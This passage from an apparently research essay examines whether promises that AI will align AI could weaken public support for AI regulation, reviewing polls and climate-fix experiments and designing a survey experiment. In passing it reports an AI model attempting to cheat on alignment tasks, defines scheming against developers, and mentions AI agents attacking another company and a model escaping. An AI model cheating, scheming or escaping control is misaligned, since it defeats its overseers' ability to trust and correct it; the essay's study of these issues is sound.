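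Mandatory standards are also a form of prevention, so this is evidence about one precaution replacing another, not about a promised fix. The same pattern appears for advanced AI itself. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66 to 21 percent. A politician who wants a ban may lose a lot of support to an opponent who offers binding rules.

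Asked to choose between required and voluntary government review of the most capable models, 65 percent chose required review and 22 percent chose voluntary review. In a separate question that offered no voluntary alternative, 65 percent also supported a formal review process before release. The voluntary option may therefore have drawn little support away from required review, but the two questions described the review differently. A proper test would randomly assign people to see the same required review with or without the voluntary alternative.

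In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Anyone who means this would want to see that demonstration, not just a promise of one, before supporting less precaution. But the institute asked respondents to agree or disagree with a statement, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when they aren't told the drawbacks.

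### Where public opinion starts

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late September survey of 2,140 American adults. In it, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and only 8 percent thought it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) thought it was too fast.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, although nearly half of those were only "somewhat" concerned. When asked what companies should do, 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, also found that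 Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

Support for AI rules is so high that a ceiling effect could hide any increase caused by reassurance (crowding in). In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent of people would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent would not. A question about how strict the standards should be, or how long a delay people would accept, would leave more room for support to rise.

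Alignment is also meant to address only part of what worries people about AI. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. A perfectly aligned system would still carry out a malicious user's intentions unless its developers had intended it to refuse.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reviewed evidence that concern about AI rises when people hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health, and tested messages on 1,063 people. They conclude that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public engagement. Participants in the focus groups supported six specific policies, such as testing by the Department of Energy and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. People who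 want rules because they worry about children or jobs have no obvious reason to stop supporting them if they hear that researchers have solved alignment.

### Trust in AI companies

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, the people most likely to promise that AI will be safe. Forty-five percent had no trust in them at all, and 3 percent trusted them a lot.

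Many people also distrust the companies' motives for proposing their own regulations. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 adults in June 2026 about regulations the industry had proposed. Forty-three percent thought the companies had designed them mainly for their own benefit, 9 percent mainly to protect the public, and 15 percent for both reasons equally. The remaining 33 percent were unsure. The question was about proposed laws, which companies could use to keep out smaller competitors. People might be less suspicious of a promise to solve alignment on that ground, or more suspicious if they saw it as an excuse to avoid laws altogether.

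The views of that third of people without an opinion may be easier to change. An even larger share, 56 percent, said they didn't know enough about the dispute when Verasight asked whether they trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to decide whether a particular model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government and 14 percent chose Anthropic.

People can support a company's voluntary safeguards without trusting the company. In 2023, several leading AI companies agreed to such safeguards at the Biden administration's request. Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?* reports that most Americans supported the commitments, though many didn't trust technology companies to develop AI responsibly or the government to regulate it. Swiss citizens similarly welcomed voluntary environmental measures but still wanted regulation.

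People can also accept a role for companies without wanting them in charge. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 American adults who should manage the most powerful AI systems. People preferred partnerships between several countries or between government and business over the other options, which included the US government, a private company and no oversight.

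The preference for government over companies is weaker in some other countries. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, government or company authority, and national or international rules. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. They also preferred government authority to self-regulation, but by only about a quarter as much. That preference came from Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference.

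The evidence is less clear on whether trusting AI companies makes people want fewer rules. In a 2023 American survey, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, 2025) found that people who trusted the companies more were less supportive of restrictions on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg, however, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation.

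The American respondents considered measures as strong as slowing development or banning advanced AI, while people in the seven countries said whether AI "requires regulation", a claim that someone who trusts the companies can easily accept. Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who saw similar levels of risk in AI. If trust reduces support for rules mainly by making AI seem less dangerous, that comparison would hide most of trust's effect.

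Neither survey can show whether trust is the cause, because people who already oppose regulation may come to trust the companies it would restrict. An experiment could test this by showing people the same claim of progress on alignment and randomly attributing it to either an AI company or independent scientists. The energy experiment also varied the source and found little difference, but it compared scientists with news outlets and did not include a company with something to gain.

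## What the findings predict for the promise that AI will align AI

Nobody has tested how the public responds to the promise of automated alignment, so any prediction has to rest on experiments on other technological fixes. Those experiments suggest that a balanced account of the plan would hardly change average support for strict AI regulation. A confident promise might lower support somewhat, but only among people who believe it.

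### What developers have promised

OpenAI made the best-known version of the promise in July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*. It said it would build an automated researcher roughly as good at alignment as a person, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align AI much smarter than people. OpenAI hoped to solve the problem within four years and pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far, but acknowledged that it might fail. It said it wanted an automated researcher because humans "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us".

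Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work later told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that computing power. The four years end in July 2027.

The more recent statements are more cautious. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and hopes it "could help us solve alignment". OpenAI reports that its current systems can do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The company also warns that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" with AI's abilities.

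On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He wants mandatory safety standards and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until those standards exist.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model, Claude, had looked for ways to train other models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattering the user. Claude's methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between a model's test scores and a perfect score. For deception they closed 85 percent on average, compared with 20 percent for methods proposed by six experienced researchers, though the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas as Claude could. Anthropic also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of Claude's work.

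In the full report on this work, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) explain that they chose these failures partly because public tests for them already exist. Where people have to judge the work themselves, they could miss an automated researcher's mistakes. Good test results also may not carry over to other models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) presented an earlier experiment in which nine copies of Claude far outperformed human researchers on a single alignment problem. According to The Decoder, the winning method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to its own production model.

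*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the general plan as a chain. Each generation of AI works with human researchers to align the next one and to estimate the chance that it is scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. People hand over more of the research at each step. The plan only works if the first AI isn't scheming. A survey text that describes the plan honestly would have to mention this condition, and many readers might find it the most worrying part.

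### How the plan compares with the tested fixes

Automated alignment resembles a different tested fix on almost every feature that might matter.

| | Automated alignment | Most similar tested fix |
|---|---|---|
| How complete it sounds | Could solve alignment, but not misuse or job losses | Geoengineering described as a partial solution |
| How near it is | March 2028, if OpenAI meets its target | None (vaccines were weeks away, large-scale carbon removal decades) |
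| How credible it is | Good results on failures that are easy to test | Direct air capture, which works on a small scale |
| How familiar it is | Chatbots are familiar, but the plan isn't | Direct air capture |
| How frightening it is | The fix is itself a powerful AI | Solar geoengineering |
| Who promises it | The companies that create the danger | Supermarkets that promised to use less plastic |

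The promise's effect on support for precaution probably depends most on its credibility. Players in the game with risky geoengineering contributed much less to prevention when the technology was reliable, and support for a carbon tax recovered when Hagmann and colleagues told people how little the green nudge would do. There is no comparable evidence on whether it matters how near the fix seems.

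Two features of automated alignment have no good parallel in the climate experiments. The first is that the fix and the danger are both powerful AI. A person who fears powerful AI may not be reassured that another one will monitor it. A ban on more capable systems would protect her from both. In the terms of the earlier model, prevention greatly reduces the chance that anyone uses the fix (a high q), which makes alarm more likely.

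The other is that strict prevention could delay the fix. A carbon tax doesn't slow research on stratospheric particles, but a ban on more capable AI would also stop companies from using that AI for alignment research. Pachocki writes that progress on alignment has generally been "very intertwined" with progress in AI overall. His example is training on human feedback, which improved early AI assistants and was also a method of aligning them. AI companies can therefore argue that strict rules would make people less safe, which is a stronger claim than saying the rules are unnecessary.

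The economic argument about vaccines applies here too, and it favours more caution. Suppose that releasing a powerful AI system now carries a 10 percent risk of an irreversible disaster. If better alignment methods will arrive in two years and cut the risk to 4 percent, waiting lowers the risk by 6 percentage points. If no better methods are coming, the risk will still be 10 percent in two years, and waiting only postpones it. So a voter who believes the promise has a good reason to want a delay, provided that alignment research can continue in the meantime. She might sensibly support a rule against releasing untested systems but oppose a ban on developing them. A survey question about "regulation" in general would not distinguish between these two policies.

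### Four conditional predictions

The odds below are judgments, not calculations. Each concerns average support for strict AI regulation among American adults soon after they read a short text, compared with support among people who read only about the problem.

There is about a three in four chance that a balanced text will change support by less than 0.1 SD in either direction. Balanced descriptions of geoengineering had little effect in the four-group American experiment, and all five outcomes in Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's experiment passed their widest equivalence test. Cherry and colleagues found slightly higher support for a carbon tax among readers, and Hart and colleagues found little effect for carbon removal. The main reason for doubt is that Americans have argued about climate policy for decades, while their views on AI are newer and may be easier to change.

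This prediction covers much of what people are likely to read now. In its September statement, OpenAI mentions the risks and asks for a legal duty to report its progress towards self-improving AI. News coverage can also be balanced. For example, Fortune (2026) reported the hope that such AI could bring a safety breakthrough, and in the next sentence that many safety experts fear it.

A message that AI *will* solve alignment, without caveats, is more likely to lower support. The chance of a fall of at least 0.05 SD is perhaps 60 percent, and a fall of more than 0.2 SD would be surprising. Support for emissions cuts fell when Raimi and colleagues described geoengineering as a major solution, and Swedes planned fewer precautions after reading about vaccines, by 0.19 SD. Support for environmental rules was about 0.09 SD lower after the good news about AI and energy, though chance could explain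 that difference.

But optimistic texts don't always reduce support for precaution. In Corner and Pidgeon's study, an optimistic message from a professor had little effect, and Magistro and colleagues found almost no effect on climate priorities when a messenger called geoengineering a substitute for emissions cuts. The average effect depends a good deal on how many people believe the message. If it lowers support by 0.3 SD among the third of readers who believe it and has no effect on the rest, the average falls by only 0.1 SD.

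The third prediction concerns people who learn that humans can't align advanced AI themselves, which was OpenAI's reason for the plan in 2023. They will probably become more worried about AI (about a two in three chance). A rise of at least 0.05 SD in their support for regulation is less likely, at about 40 percent. In the four-group experiment, readers of the geoengineering text became clearly more convinced that delay would mean relying on dangerous technology, but their policy views hardly changed. A ceiling effect could also hide a rise, or the news could make people fatalistic. In Raimi and colleagues' study, support for emissions cuts fell after people read an article about a possible disaster, and someone who hears that experts can't control advanced AI may doubt that regulators can.

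The confident promise should reduce support for precaution less if it comes from an AI company than if it comes from an independent scientist (about 65 percent likely), because many people will not believe the company. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. Scott-Buechler found that a fossil fuel company's endorsement made people less favourable to a carbon removal law, and in Switzerland promises of self-regulation substantially reduced support for a law only when they were credible. People who remember the 2023 pledge of computing power have a further reason for doubt.

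Disbelief would leave support for regulation roughly unchanged, while reactance would raise it. A rise through reactance is unlikely, with a chance of perhaps one in five, because a company that announces research results isn't telling anyone to give up a policy. It would be more likely if the company also said that new laws were now unnecessary.

The companies' own warnings make the effect of distrust harder to predict. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (September 2026) asked what the companies had to gain by warning that their systems could endanger humanity. A company that has admitted a danger may sound more believable when it later claims to have reduced it. But people who saw the warnings as a tactic will probably see the promise as a tactic too.

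### What shifts of this size would mean

Suppose that concern about the pace of AI follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that everyone above a certain point on it says AI is moving too fast. In AP-NORC's survey, 64 percent said so, which puts that point 0.36 SD below the average. If a message made everyone 0.05 SD less concerned, the average would be 0.31 SD above that point, and 62 percent would still say so. A shift of 0.19 SD, as large as the one in Sweden, would lower the share to 57 percent.

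The table applies the same calculation to two results from the Quinnipiac University Poll and to an invented ballot measure.

| Position | Share now | After a fall of 0.05 SD | After a fall of 0.19 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require independent safety standards | 86% | 85% | 81% |
| AI is moving too fast | 64% | 62% | 57% |
| Stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate them | 30% | 28% | 24% |
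| Vote for an invented ballot measure | 51% | 49% | 43% |

Neither shift would come close to ending majority support for safety standards. With the larger shift, the strictest position would lose about a fifth of its supporters, and even the smaller one could change the result of a close vote. Real opinion wouldn't shift so evenly. If only people who already had mild views changed their minds, more of them might cross the cut-off than the table implies, while changes among people with strong views might not show up in these percentages.

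### Objections to the analogy

One short text is a poor substitute for years of advertising and news. This objection is serious because even a small effect can add up if it lasts. Suppose each message lowers support by 0.05 SD and people see one a week. If 80 percent of the accumulated effect fades before the next message, the total levels off at 0.05/0.8, or about 0.06 SD. If only 20 percent fades, it levels off at 0.05/0.2, or 0.25 SD, which is larger than the effect in Sweden. The rate of fading therefore matters more than the size of the first effect.

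There is little evidence on how quickly such effects fade. Bolsen and colleagues conclude from surveys about five days apart that descriptions of geoengineering can have a powerful and durable effect on opinion. The most durable effect in their experiment came from an emotional warning, so an optimistic promise may not last as long. They also note that people usually meet conflicting opinions in everyday life. In their earlier experiment, a message that scientists agreed on geoengineering research raised support for it, but not when people also read about the risks. AI companies would face similar opposition, because critics and safety researchers would answer any campaign. But views on a technology may fade at a different rate from views on a law, so the objection remains a good reason not to apply these predictions to a long campaign.

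Another objection is that public opinion may matter less than lobbying. Wagner told Anthropocene Magazine that it "matters a lot less than what vested interests want". An AI company that wants to avoid a law can take its promise straight to ministers and legislators, and this could work even if the promise has no effect on voters. Malhotra and colleagues found that modest voluntary programmes made even government officials less inclined to seek strict rules. The predictions above therefore apply only to voters, and crowding out could well be stronger among officials. Public opinion still has some influence, particularly where voters decide on a law directly, as the Swiss did on corporate liability.

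Support for AI rules may also have little to do with alignment, since people may want them to protect jobs or children, or to prevent misuse. That would fit the prediction of small average effects. It applies less to a ban on AI smarter than humans, because fear of losing control is one of the main reasons to want one. A promise about alignment could therefore weaken support for a ban without changing support for safety standards.

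Finally, people use AI every day and read about its failures, whereas they can't observe stratospheric particles at work. An incident could easily affect their views of AI more than a promise does. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for about two weeks, and focus group participants found catastrophic risk much more plausible once they had heard about an OpenAI model's escape. A promise's effect measured in a month without incidents might not hold a week after the next incident. Researchers could account for this by running the same experiment at several times.

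### The missing experiment

Researchers could test these predictions by randomly assigning people to seven groups. All but the first group would read the same opening paragraph, which explains that AI systems sometimes pursue aims their developers didn't intend and mentions no remedy.

| Group | What people read next | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrelated | (Two texts that have nothing to do with AI) | – |
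| 2. Salience control | A text of the same length on an unrelated subject | – |
| 3. Balanced | The plan for automated alignment, its results and its risks | Independent scientist |
| 4. Confident | AI will solve alignment | Independent scientist |
| 5. Confident, company | The same words as group 4 | AI company |
| 6. Company against laws | The same, plus a statement that new laws are unnecessary | AI company |
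| 7. Humans can't do it | The balanced text, plus a statement that people can't supervise much smarter AI themselves | Independent scientist |

Most comparisons would be with group 2, which would read an unrelated text. This would address a weakness in the carbon-tax vote, where the control group had less to read. Comparing groups 5 and 4 would isolate the effect of the messenger, comparing groups 7 and 3 would test for alarm, and comparing groups 6 and 5 would test for reactance.

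The recruitment notice shouldn't mention AI. Before reading anything, people would answer questions about their politics, their worry about AI and their trust in AI companies. The researchers would use only these answers to adjust the results and define subgroups.

The main questions should ask what people would give up for prevention, since most people agree to "safety standards" in general. For example, the researchers could ask how many months of delay people would accept for a medical AI system so that inspectors could test it first. They should ask separately about rules on release, a ban on developing more capable systems, and whether a ban should exempt alignment research. Participants could also divide a small real payment among themselves, a group that campaigns for strict AI laws, and an unrelated charity.

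To find out *why* support changed, the researchers would need to measure each part of the earlier model:

- how likely people think it is that AI systems will escape human control, and how bad that would be
- how much of the danger they expect alignment research to remove
- how much they fear having AI do that research
- whether they believed the text, and whether they felt it "tried to pressure me"

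Reactance would be the best explanation if people in group 6 felt more pressured than those in group 5 and wanted stricter rules, but were no more afraid of AI. Disbelief would be the best explanation if they just believed the claim less and their policy views matched those of group 2. Half the participants should answer the policy questions before the ones about pressure, fear and belief, because asking about losing control could alarm people in every group.

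The sample has to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5 percent threshold, each group needs about this many people:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection (the power). For a difference of 0.1 SD, n is about 1,570 per group, or 11,000 people across the seven groups. Halving the difference to 0.05 SD quadruples this to about 6,300 per group, or 44,000 in all. If the true effect is zero, an equivalence test would need about 1,710 people per group for an 80 percent chance of showing that the effect is smaller than 0.1 SD.

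At the stricter 1 percent significance threshold that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo used, the experiment would need more people, about 2,340 per group, to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. They also lost almost 9 percent of their participants to failed attention and comprehension checks, so researchers running the new experiment should recruit more people than the formula requires.

Adjusting for the answers people gave beforehand can save a lot of money. If those answers explain half of the variation in policy views, the required sample falls by half. A rough calculation suggests that such an adjustment removed about two-thirds of the variation in the four-group geoengineering experiment. AI divides the parties less neatly than climate change does, so half may be more realistic. About 3,150 people per group, or 22,000 in all, would then be enough to detect a difference of 0.05 SD. Paying each participant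 £1.25, as Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo did, would cost about £27,500 before the panel's fees. The researchers would probably have to use several panels, because in 2022 the largest representative sample that Prolific could supply was 2,500 people.

A follow-up could test the objection about repetition. The researchers would survey everyone again a week later, then send half of groups 4 and 5 a new version of the promise every week for two months. Half of those recipients would also see replies from critics. The researchers could compare both sets of recipients with people who read the promise only once to estimate how quickly its effect fades and whether it builds up when critics don't reply.
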